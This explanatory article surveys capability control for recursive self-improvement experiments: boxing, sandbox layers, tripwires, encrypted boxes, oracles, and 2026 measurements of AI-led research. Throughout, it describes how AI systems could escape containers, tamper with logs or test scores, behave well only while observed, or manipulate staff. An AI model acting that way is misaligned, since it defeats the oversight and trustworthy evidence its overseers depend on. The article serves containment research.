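# Boxing, resource limits and other capability controls for experiments that might lead to recursive self-improvement

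## What capability control is, and why self-improvement experiments need it

Capability control is the part of AI safety that limits what an AI system can do, whatever its goals. For example, a developer can run a model on a machine with no network connection, cap its computing time, or halt an experiment once a test score passes a set level. Its counterpart, motivation selection, shapes what a system is trying to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out both terms in *Superintelligence* (2014), and they are still in use. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Capability control method* draws the same distinction.

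Bostrom introduces the distinction between motivation selection and capability control through an old problem in economics. In a commentary on his book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher gives the example of someone who hires an agent to find a house. The client cannot see how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent cares more about the fee than about the house. There are partial remedies for human agents, such as paying managers in company shares. The developer of an AI agent has less to rely on. Watching its behaviour gives weak assurance, because a capable system with bad goals could behave well for as long as it was weak or under observation. Motivation selection tries to remove bad goals, while capability control limits the damage a system could do if it has them. This makes capability control attractive to people who experiment on systems whose goals they cannot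 confirm. In Bostrom's view, developers must have either kind of measure in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because they may be unable to impose one afterwards.

### Four classes of control

Bostrom sorts capability control into four classes.

| Class | What it limits | Example | In ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The channels through which a system can affect the world or learn about it | A computer in a radio-proof room that can answer only "yes" or "no" | Isolation, and limits on what goes in and comes out |
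| Incentive methods | What a system stands to gain by misbehaving | Reward codes in a secure store, which the operators destroy if the AI tries to seize them | Removing the reason to break out |
| Stunting | The system's abilities or its information | Slow hardware, little memory, or data on peptide chemistry and nothing else | Limits on compute, memory, time and knowledge |
| Tripwires | How far an experiment can run before it halts | Regular ability tests, with a shutdown if a skill climbs too fast | Alarms, thresholds and off-switches |

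The classes overlap somewhat. Withholding data from a system counts as stunting but closely resembles boxing. Danaher finds the incentive class confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. The complaint has some force, since a reward scheme does not reduce what the system can do, and in the reward-code example the designers even choose the system's goal, which is to collect the codes. Grouping incentives with the other capability controls makes more sense because the safety comes from surroundings that the operators arrange and does not require the system to share their aims.

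*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, raises the more serious complaint that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a dangerous system, and that a careless developer may overtake a careful one in the meantime. Bostrom himself treats capability control as auxiliary to motivation selection. The guide adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI might be almost as useful as an unrestrained one that shared its owner's goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. In an experiment, delay is much of the purpose anyway. A team that studies a self-modifying program for two weeks needs controls that hold for two weeks and a safe way to end the run. It needs more than that only if something the program produced will be used afterwards, which is often the aim of self-improvement research.

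### From confined programs to self-rewriting ones

Computer scientists were working on confinement long before there was AI that needed it. In 1973 Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, about how a customer who gives private data to someone else's program can be sure that the program does not pass it on. Blocking the obvious routes, such as files and messages, is not enough, because the program can also leak data through effects that nobody designed for communication. For instance, it can make a shared machine busier or idler in a pattern that another program can measure. Lampson called these covert channels. They are a type of side channel, an unintended path by which information or influence crosses the boundary of a container (the software, hardware and procedures that isolate the program). Lampson was concerned with ordinary programs that somebody might have written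 dishonestly. In a 2012 paper, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied the problem to AI, where the confined program may be smarter than the people who built the container.

The reason for expecting such a program goes back further, to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, popularised the name "seed AI" for a program that starts out modest and grows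 by rewriting its own source code. Each rewrite is supposed to make it a better programmer and so make the next rewrite easier. Whether such growth speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which several researchers have tried to model mathematically.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. People use the phrase for three different arrangements, and the controls have to do different things in each.

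In the most modest self-improvement experiments, a fixed model rewrites the code around it. An AI agent consists of a model, whose abilities lie in numerical weights set by training, and a scaffold of instructions, tools and control code that determines what the model receives and what happens to its output. The agent can edit the scaffold, try the new version on a set of tasks and keep it if the score rises. The weights never change, so the model's own ability limits the gains, although it is hard to know in advance where that limit lies. A laboratory can run the whole loop inside a sandbox, a container made of software.

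AI can also do research that people use to train its successor. The system writes training code, runs experiments or produces training data, and people decide which results to use and when to start an expensive training run. The successor has new weights and possibly new abilities. Because people make these decisions in every round, the company has natural places to stop. But tight isolation would make the AI much less useful, because it has to work on the company's real code and computers.

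In a closed loop, AI systems propose the changes, train the successor, judge whether it is better and hand the work over, all without people. Human review no longer sets the pace, and every control has to be automatic or in place beforehand. Good described this arrangement, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar definition when it measures its distance from RSI: AI that can develop the next generation of AI entirely by itself. AI companies are aiming to get at least part of the way there. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

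The difference between the last two arrangements can shrink without anybody intending it. If staff must approve each training run but in practice approve whatever the AI recommends, the company is running something close to a closed loop.

### The circularity of testing

These experiments would be easier to justify if developers could first establish that the system was harmless. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains why they cannot simply work in that order. It predicts that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with at least the general range of human ability, will be experimental and have bugs. The AGI might even emerge unexpectedly from a design for a narrower task, in which case its makers would be running it without suitable precautions.

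In their worked example, a very capable system has no hostile goal and aims only for a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. It explores the game thoroughly, finds programming errors and exploits them. Human players have done the same, and some have used the errors to execute their own code. By executing its own code, the system can set the game's four-byte score field to its maximum, 2³¹ − 1. Some test software, however, copies the score into a wider number format before passing it to the AI, so the system may be able to get a far higher score by escaping from the simulated console to the computer that hosts it. By then it has broken out of a restricted environment twice and received an enormous reward each time. It is now running on a server, from which it might discover the internet and many other games of Mario whose scores it could try to raise.

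Babcock and colleagues generalise from this to subgoals that would serve many, but not all, final goals. A system that knows it is being tested has reason to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is for. It also has reason to take control of the test environment and copy itself to other computers, and so to look for security flaws that would allow both. The test itself may therefore do harm. Its result may also be worthless, because a system that can alter the logs or guess what the examiners hope to see can pass without having that property. Testing is still the main way to learn what a system can do and what goals it has, but Babcock and colleagues warn that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

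Self-improvement undermines two ways of making experiments on AI systems safer. The first is to begin with systems too weak to do damage and move up in small steps, using each result to justify the next. This works when the system stays the same while people examine it, but a self-improving system changes by design, so an assessment may be out of date within days. The second is to build a container for a much stronger system than developers believe they have. Babcock and colleagues recommend this, along with requirements such as tamper-proof logs and a secure reset after each test. But the safety margin shrinks as the system improves, and choosing the right margin requires forecasting the improvement that the experiment was supposed to measure. Self-modification also removes a layer of defense. An ordinary program would have to exploit a memory error to run arbitrary code within its own process,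 but a program with permission to write new modules for itself can already do so.

Babcock and colleagues thought that "light" containment, about as burdensome as using a software library, was enough for the AI research of 2016, but unlikely to be enough for systems that had demonstrated an ability to improve themselves.

Some early readers of Bostrom doubted that the danger was real. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who saw misbehaving AI as an engineering problem that people would fix by reprogramming it, and who called AIs reprogramming themselves "the least likely of many scenarios". The reviewer Brian Clegg wondered why nobody could just cut the power. Babcock and colleagues answer this point by saying that an AI that understands its situation can look for ways around the off-switch, and that containment is the work of making sure the switch still functions.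 Kelly's doubt is partly empirical, and by 2026 there was some evidence against it.

### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its compute, the computation available for training and running models. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August and collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

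*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic determined which work Claude "led". Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the work in each category gets done, and a separate Claude grader assigned it a level on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude leads the work at AL4, where it does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. The share of work that Claude led had been under 1% in February. None of the work assessed reached full autonomy.

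Since Claude models did the grading, any bias in how they judge AI involvement affects the whole index. AI could also lead most of the tasks without setting the pace of progress, if the next model depends mostly on a few decisions that people still make. Counts of code need the same caution. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output still more than doubles in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

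The closest outside look came on November 5, 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models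 lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, meaning 80% of the added speed rather than of all progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, then on a simple additive reading AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. A resource limit that capped only training compute might therefore have done little to slow an acceleration that came largely from elsewhere.

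Readers cannot check the central estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The stated aim was to withhold details that could speed up other developers. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and scores are nearing the maximum, so their link to messier work is uncertain. METR also did not find a closed loop. According to Bot Mutiny, the evaluators judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life". Anthropic is therefore well into the arrangement in which AI does research and people train the successor,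 but it has not reached Kelly's scenario of an AI that reprograms itself on its own.

How soon such experiments might lead to recursive self-improvement is disputed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance that calls for new safeguards, and the company says in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, interprets METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It finds it plausible that Anthropic's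 models had passed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but accepts that the catastrophic risk from its models at that time was low.

Mowshowitz (2026) goes furthest in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, remarking that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full RSI. That extrapolation assumes that faster progress will speed up later progress, but METR measured about a year of faster progress, much of it on benchmarks nearing their maximum scores. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is weaker than evidence that none exists, but it gives developers little reason to delay building containment.

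## How isolation is meant to work

A container for AI experiments has to stop the system from affecting the outside world without permission and ensure that researchers get an accurate record of what the system did. Babcock and colleagues included both aims in their 2016 definition of containment. Ideally, they write, each step of an AI's operation would work like a pure, deterministic mathematical function, always giving the same output for the same input and changing nothing else. Real computers depart from this ideal in many ways, and the six requirements for a container correspond to those departures.

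### The six requirements

The most familiar requirement is to prevent unintended input and output channels. Even without internet access, a system might communicate through radio interference from its hardware, read deleted files that remain on the disk, or leave information that can be found in a later test. Inputs are easy to overlook. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox with no outside network access apart from internal proxies to language models, and told it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Some of the clues were in network settings and security certificates. Because AISI had told the agent to look, the test measured what an agent can learn and is only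 weak evidence of whether agents look unprompted. Even so, a system that knows who is testing it can better guess what result they hope for.

Logs and debugging information must be outside the AI's control. A debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, should show the programmer the computation that took place, not something the AI chose to present. Common debuggers don't guarantee this, because their makers did not expect them to be used on malicious programs. Flaws in a debugger may let the program under inspection mislead the programmer or even break out of its sandbox.

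Researchers also need reliable tripwires, which are checks that run alongside the system and shut it down if, for example, it enters a part of the computer that it has no reason to use. The AI must not be able to remove these tripwires or study them in detail, even if it can examine everything else about itself. This exception is awkward in self-improvement research, where the aim is to let a system read and revise its own workings. Someone has to decide before the run which parts are off limits.

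Reproducibility means that researchers can add measuring tools, run the system again on the same inputs and get the same result. Without it, they cannot study odd behaviour that occurred only once. All randomness should come from a recorded seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of "random" choices, and none from accidents such as which of two parallel processes finishes first. This is still hard to achieve. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a survey of test environments for AI, lists changes to software defaults, graphics-processor code and online model services among the things that can alter a rerun even when nobody has touched the system under test.

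The last two requirements keep one test from spoiling another. Secure reset means restoring the hardware to a clean state after each test. The AI must therefore never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into devices, because a dormant copy of the AI there could survive an ordinary disk wipe. Test isolation means that experiments on the same hardware cannot communicate through side channels. If an old and a new version of a self-improving system could exchange information during a comparison, the measured improvement would be unreliable. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for AI agents on shared computing clusters, similarly recommends a fresh sandbox for every session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one session to the next.

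No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues thought existing techniques and monitoring systems could meet them if combined with a few new components.

### Pressure without hostility

The *Super Mario Brothers* player that breaks out of its simulated console shows why a container has to be strong even when nobody suspects the system of bad intentions. Babcock and colleagues point out that programming errors would be as much a part of the player's world as electricity is of ours. A thorough search for points will find both the effects the game's designers intended and those they overlooked, because nothing in the game distinguishes them. The container's boundary is also part of that world, so if crossing it raises the score, the search favours crossing it.

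Container designers don't need to know why an agent might do something harmful. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI coding agents on Apple computers and treats the agent as the adversary whatever has gone wrong. An outsider may have hidden instructions in a document the agent reads, or the agent may have made a dangerous mistake by itself, and the sandbox has to stop the same actions in both cases. The drawback is that a well-behaved agent works under the same restrictions.

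### The layers

In 2017 Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy followed their paper with a longer one for people who build such software. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* sorts the available mechanisms into five categories.

| Layer | How it confines a program | What it keeps out | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language rules | The programming language permits only certain operations | Actions the code does not contain, such as network connections | Unsafe libraries, and hardware faults that a computation can trigger |
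| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system refuses anything outside a stated list of files and resources | Most of the host's files, devices and services | Flaws in the kernel, which all programs on the machine share |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system runs inside another | Direct control of hardware and firmware | Flaws in the virtualization software, and graphics processors |
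| Instruction-level emulation | Software imitates the processor one instruction at a time | Direct use of the real processor | Very slow |
| Physical disconnection | The computer has no link to outside networks | Internet access | Improvised connections, radio emissions, and no protection for tests or hardware |

Operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines differ in which kernel a program uses. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware. Programs in ordinary software containers share the host's kernel, and according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a single flaw in it is enough for an escape. A program in a virtual machine runs on a separate kernel. If it takes over that kernel, it must still get through the software that runs the virtual machine. Large cloud companies use small, stripped-down virtual machines to run strangers' code. Prasakis considers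 these stronger than containers, but leaves open how they compare with operating-system sandboxes that enforce a detailed policy inside the kernel.

AI research puts unusual strain on all of these layers. Machine-learning libraries are often written for speed in languages that allow memory errors. Training requires graphics processors, whose complicated drivers need low-level access to the hardware. It also requires many computers working together, which the makers of most sandboxes did not plan for. Babcock and colleagues searched public records of security flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The rate at which new ones were being found suggested that there were many more.

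A layer can also be strong on one side and weak on another. Even an excellent virtual machine doesn't stop data from leaving through a permitted connection. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary that protects the host computer from the network boundary, which protects the user's data and other people's machines. An OpenAI agent reached the internet in 2026 by getting past controls on the network side. AISI adds a third axis, tooling, which covers the tools the model may use and whether it may run code.

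In ordinary use, many people run coding agents without any isolation. In Prasakis's survey of 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The sample was informal and came largely from the author's own networks, so the figure is only a rough indication. The most common sandboxes, including those the big AI companies build into their coding agents, rely on operating-system or language isolation rather than a separate kernel.

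### Why disconnection is not enough

Physically disconnecting the computer, or air-gapping it, seems the simplest answer and is often possible in a laboratory. Babcock and colleagues accept that this removes many channels. They doubt it removes all of them, because developers who run into technical problems may connect the machine "just for now", and a computer gives off radio signals that vary with what it computes. Shielding against these signals exists but is used mostly by the military.

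Their main objection is that an air gap addresses only one of the six requirements. It does not stop a system from editing its test scores, disabling a monitor or altering the firmware of the machine it runs on. Suppose a self-improving program on a disconnected computer learns to inflate the score researchers use to choose between versions. No data leaves the building, but the researchers now believe the program is better or safer than it is. They may then take it out of isolation and use it, which could cause harm outside.

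### Defense in depth

Babcock and colleagues propose nesting several isolation mechanisms, since each is likely to have flaws. An AI can then probe an outer layer only after breaking through the inner ones. They place intrusion detection in the outer layers, where the AI has more trouble finding it, so that developers have a chance to end the run after the first break. Some routes, such as gaining control through its outputs, let an AI skip several layers at once, so these routes need the strongest protection.

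Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give numbers for what layering gains. They wrote about techniques for aligning AI, but the arithmetic also applies to containers. If *n* layers fail independently, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and harm occurs only when all of them fail, the probability of harm is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If ten layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. A single layer that is ten times as reliable will fail one time in a hundred. But if the ten layers always fail in the same circumstances, they will all fail together one time in ten, and the single layer is the better choice. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw opens every layer, adding more layers cannot bring the risk below 1%.

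Separate controls often share flaws. Operating-system sandboxes on one computer, for example, all depend on the same kernel, which is one reason the 2017 guidelines advise developers to combine mechanisms from different categories. Singh and colleagues describe a physical case in which a robot's software stop command waits in the same blocked message queue as the commands it should override, so one fault disables what look like two separate controls.

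The AI's ability is also a shared cause of failure. A system that can find a new flaw in virtualization software can probably find one in an operating-system sandbox too. Multiplying the layers' failure rates, as measured on weaker systems, will therefore give far too low an estimate of the chance that they all fail. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares defense in depth to the combined use of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. The comparison works for accidents, but an AI, unlike a virus, may deliberately look for gaps in the defenses. The report considers defense in depth unlikely to be sufficient alone, because the approach focuses on accidents and malfunctions.

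Safeguards can also share flaws when similar AI models build and check them, which matters more as AI writes more of the code at AI companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models build, defend and test. If similar models fill all three roles, the builder can introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never looks for. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. If a laboratory had one model write a container and a model from the same family inspect it, the inspection would not be a fully independent check.

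Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, worry that teams that develop containment mechanisms separately may never fit them together, which leaves isolated pockets that nothing controls. They argue from an analogy with antivirus software, not from tests of a container. Their argument is compatible with using dissimilar layers. The mechanisms should fail in different ways, but somebody should still be responsible for the gaps between them and for system-wide alarms.

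### When a system writes its own code

A system that may write new modules for itself does not need to exploit a memory error, as other software would. This weakens the innermost layer in particular, because language rules depend on what the code leaves out, and the system decides what the code contains.

Babcock and colleagues suggest building a tool that inspects a virtual machine and determines whether it is running any code that is not on an approved list. This suits a fixed program, but a self-modifying program produces unlisted code as a normal part of the experiment, so the experimenters must either have every change approved or give up the check. If people approve the changes, the system can improve only as fast as they can review them. If another AI approves them, it may have the same blind spots as the system it is reviewing.

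A successor model raises a different difficulty. Its code can be identical to its predecessor's while its weights, and therefore its abilities, are very different, so a check on code would let it through. In both cases, isolation depends more on the outer layers, which restrict what a program can reach regardless of what it is.

### What the software leaves out

The layers address only part of the containment problem, which Babcock and colleagues divided into seven subproblems in 2017: threat modeling, the tradeoff between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires and graceful degradation. The layers are the concrete mechanisms. Graceful degradation means that the container as a whole stays secure when one part fails, and Babcock and colleagues propose defense in depth to achieve it.

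Threat modeling means working out what threats the container faces. They add self-improvement and resource acquisition to the subgoals in their earlier paper, such as self-copying. They argue that assuming these subgoals sets an upper limit on how hard the problem can be, even if an AI turns out not to have them. The likely attack depends on what the system is good at. A strong hacker would look for security flaws, a strong engineer might find unexpected side channels, and a strong manipulator would work on the staff. Developers who know only a system's average ability therefore do not know which defense needs the most attention, and a self-improving system's mix of skills may change during the run.

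Sensitive information includes anything that could help the system plan an escape, such as personal details of the researchers, manuals for the machine it runs on, or books on persuasion. Because the researchers control everything the system learns from, secrecy is more practical here than in ordinary computer security, where experts usually distrust protection that depends on it. Withholding information conflicts with attempts to teach an AI human values, because that requires information about people. It is also of little use with a model that has already trained on much of the internet.

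Human risks to isolation include stress, espionage, and an employee who releases the system because they believe it is right. Very few people need to deal with the AI directly, which makes it easier to select and train them, but they are exposed to whatever trickery it is capable of.

Researchers may not use a container at all if it is hard to work with. The guidelines sort measures into light, medium and heavy by how much they burden the research. A secure container that gets in the way is also dangerous, because at some point a researcher will break something essential to get around it.

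Babcock and colleagues want containment for the period in which researchers test and repair systems that should eventually be safe without it, because experience with software suggests that nobody will get such a system right on the first attempt. They make this argument in the guidelines in reply to writers who thought containment hopeless, though they agree that it is no long-term solution. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had written that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought confinement impractical in the long run.

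### Running an AI under encryption

All the layers so far depend on software or hardware that may have undiscovered flaws. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed a box whose security would rest on mathematics. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A computer that has only the public key can run an encrypted program, but the result is also encrypted, and only the holder of a separate secret key can read it.

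Christiano imagines an untrusted self-improving AI that might be able to design a safe one. The operators encrypt the AI, keep the secret key well away from it and let it run. It writes its proposed design to an encrypted output. The operators then destroy the AI and, still under encryption, run an automatic test of whether the design is certifiably safe. They decrypt only the test's one-bit answer. If the design passes, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output; otherwise they do nothing more.

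Christiano argues that if an AI runs encrypted, no feasible computation could detect its influence on its surroundings. An observer who could detect this influence could also tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would mean breaking the encryption. The heat and radio emissions that can leak information across an air gap would therefore carry no usable message. The argument assumes that a certain lattice problem is too hard to solve in practice and that the secret key does not leak through a side channel.

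Readers objected mostly to the safety test. One commenter argued that proofs that could keep a program safe as it modifies itself would be too weak to vet a finished AI written by a hostile superintelligence. Christiano updated the post to concede that certifying safety is probably very difficult, and recast the scheme as a general quarantine. The quarantine works best for a question with one correct answer that a computer can verify, because an AI that can choose between several correct answers gains some influence through its choice.

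The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Christiano himself wrote that the scheme works "at great expense", and the 2017 guidelines class it as heavy containment. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) puts the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times ordinary computation and judges this impractical for the foreseeable future, even allowing for better hardware. A calculation that now takes a day would take almost three years at the low end and about 2,700 years at the high end. An encrypted box is also better suited to getting an answer out of a dangerous system than to studying one, because encryption hides the AI's workings from the researchers too. They cannot watch how it improves itself unless they decrypt part of what it does, and that reopens a channel.

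### A sandbox as an experiment

Singh and colleagues start from the evidence that a sandbox produces. They define it as the whole experiment around a system, and write it as a tuple, an ordered list, of eight parts:

*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

Their example is a warehouse robot on a test stand.

| Part | Meaning | In the robot test |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | System under test | The robot's control software |
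| *E* | Environment | A simulated warehouse, with a real gripper and load |
| *B* | Boundary | A separate network and a guarded work area |
| *C* | Inputs the experimenters can vary | Positions of objects, added delays |
| *M* | Measurement | Records of force and of when commands arrive |
| *I* | Intervention | A relay that trips if contact exceeds the permitted limit |
| *A* | Preserved evidence | The recorded data, software version and gripper calibration |
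| *R* | Residual risk | Contact with people, and combinations of delays nobody tried |

The tuple covers five overlapping types of sandbox: simulations, digital twins (models linked to a real machine), security test ranges, trials under a regulator's supervision, and environments for software agents. Singh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in all of them. In a containment breach, harm gets out through *B*. In evidentiary corruption, something alters the environment, inputs, measurements or records, and people draw a false conclusion from an experiment that may have stayed contained. Babcock and colleagues also meant their container to prevent both failures, but the newer framework adds a rule for how much people can conclude from a result.

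The rule grades each kind of evidence that a claim needs as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and caps the claim at the lowest grade. If *e*(*d*) is the grade for a kind of evidence *d*, and Rel(*D*) is the set that claim *D* cannot do without, then

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), for all *d* in Rel(*D*)

Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks on simulated websites, and its developer concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. If the records are complete and the runs repeatable, those two grades are strong. But nobody has shown that the agent's permissions would hold on a real account, so that grade is absent and the claim is unsupported. Running ten times as many simulated tasks would not change this. The developer can claim only that the agent completes most of its tasks with the simulated tools it was given.

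The grades are qualitative judgments by Singh and colleagues, who ran no new experiments. Even a strong grade in every category would not prove a system safe. The rule is most useful for finding what an argument is missing. In a self-improvement experiment, that is often the identity of *U*, which changes during the run, so any claim about the resulting version needs a test of that version.

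## Limits on what goes in and what comes out

A container that let nothing out would be safe but useless, because researchers have to see an experiment's results to learn from it. They may then act on what they see. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that a danger remains even if the container works perfectly, because the system can still affect the world through its answers.

Lampson distinguished covert channels from legitimate ones. Yampolskiy explains in *The AI containment problem* that legitimate channels are those the designers built for communication, such as a text terminal. Engineers can try to close every covert channel, but they can only narrow the legitimate one, because closing it would make the experiment pointless.

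### The oracle proposal

One way to restrict a system's inputs and outputs is to let it do nothing except answer questions. Bostrom called this kind of system an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews ways of controlling an oracle that might have dangerous goals. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, summarises the precautions.

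The physical limits are deliberately crude. The oracle sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and the cage may itself be inside a concrete bunker. The oracle has no manipulators and little or no control over moving parts, so it cannot start building things. A human gatekeeper can set off explosives around it. The companion paper recommends such "dumb" barriers because an oracle might hack an elaborate electronic lock but could not break through a wall.

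Operators can also restrict the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt to manipulate the operators. Resetting the oracle after each run prevents some long-term plans, but a self-improvement experiment cannot reset everything because each round has to build on the one before.

Operators can check the answers too. They ask questions that people could answer given enough time, collect the oracle's answers, and only then choose at random which ones to verify, so the oracle cannot know in advance which will be checked. The companion paper suggests that a thousand verified answers would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness. If all thousand were correct, the operators could be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions was below about 0.3%. But an oracle that lied once in 100,000 answers would pass this test 99% of the time,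 and a single lie might do serious damage.

Another check is to ask several oracles the same question without letting them communicate with each other. A lie goes undetected only if they all give the same false answer, which is unlikely if their designs and goals differ. Oracles built by similar methods offer less protection, for the same reason that similar models are poor inspectors of each other's code.

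The choice of questions also matters. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, describes a range of possible oracles, from one that answers anything to a specialist that replies "yes", "no" or "unknown" on a single topic. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, would limit how many questions people ask. If each use of a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is

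(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If each use of a system carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of no failure in 10,000 uses is only about 37%. Assuming the same independent risk for every use may be reasonable for accidental errors, but not for a system that behaves well until a question gives it an opportunity to exploit. Turchin also suggests asking a powerful oracle once for the code of a narrower AI, which could then do the rest of the work. This reduces the number of questions put to the oracle, but a program is much longer than a one-word answer and much harder to check.

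The companion paper argues that imperfect precautions are still worth having, even if an oracle might talk its way out, and that a safe oracle is an easier goal than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that this limited form of AI "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

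Yudkowsky has objected that an oracle is less passive than it sounds, because picking out the correct answer from many wrong ones is a goal like any other, and more computing power would help achieve it. Some later designs try to remove the oracle's motive to manipulate its readers, for instance by guaranteeing that it shuts down before anyone sees the answer.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, in which developers would create AI inside a simulated world whose laws prevented any action within it from reaching the outside. The systems could act freely there, and even build improved successors over many generations, while people watched to see whether they were benign. Chalmers called the ideal a "leakproof" singularity, where "singularity" means the intelligence explosion and what follows it.

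He then argued that full leakproofing "is impossible, or at least pointless", and Yampolskiy quotes this with approval. The simulated world is useful only if it affects people, who must at least be able to observe it, and observing it lets information out. People also control whether the systems get more access to the real world, so a system that understood its observers could behave in ways that led them to grant it, even without conversation.

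For that reason, Chalmers also wanted to keep information from leaking in. The systems should not communicate with people or read human texts, and their world should contain as few hints as possible that somebody designed it. He still thought a superintelligence would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. But he expected simulation to give people at least an initial period to observe earlier and weaker systems, and he thought simulation was almost certainly safer than starting with robots.

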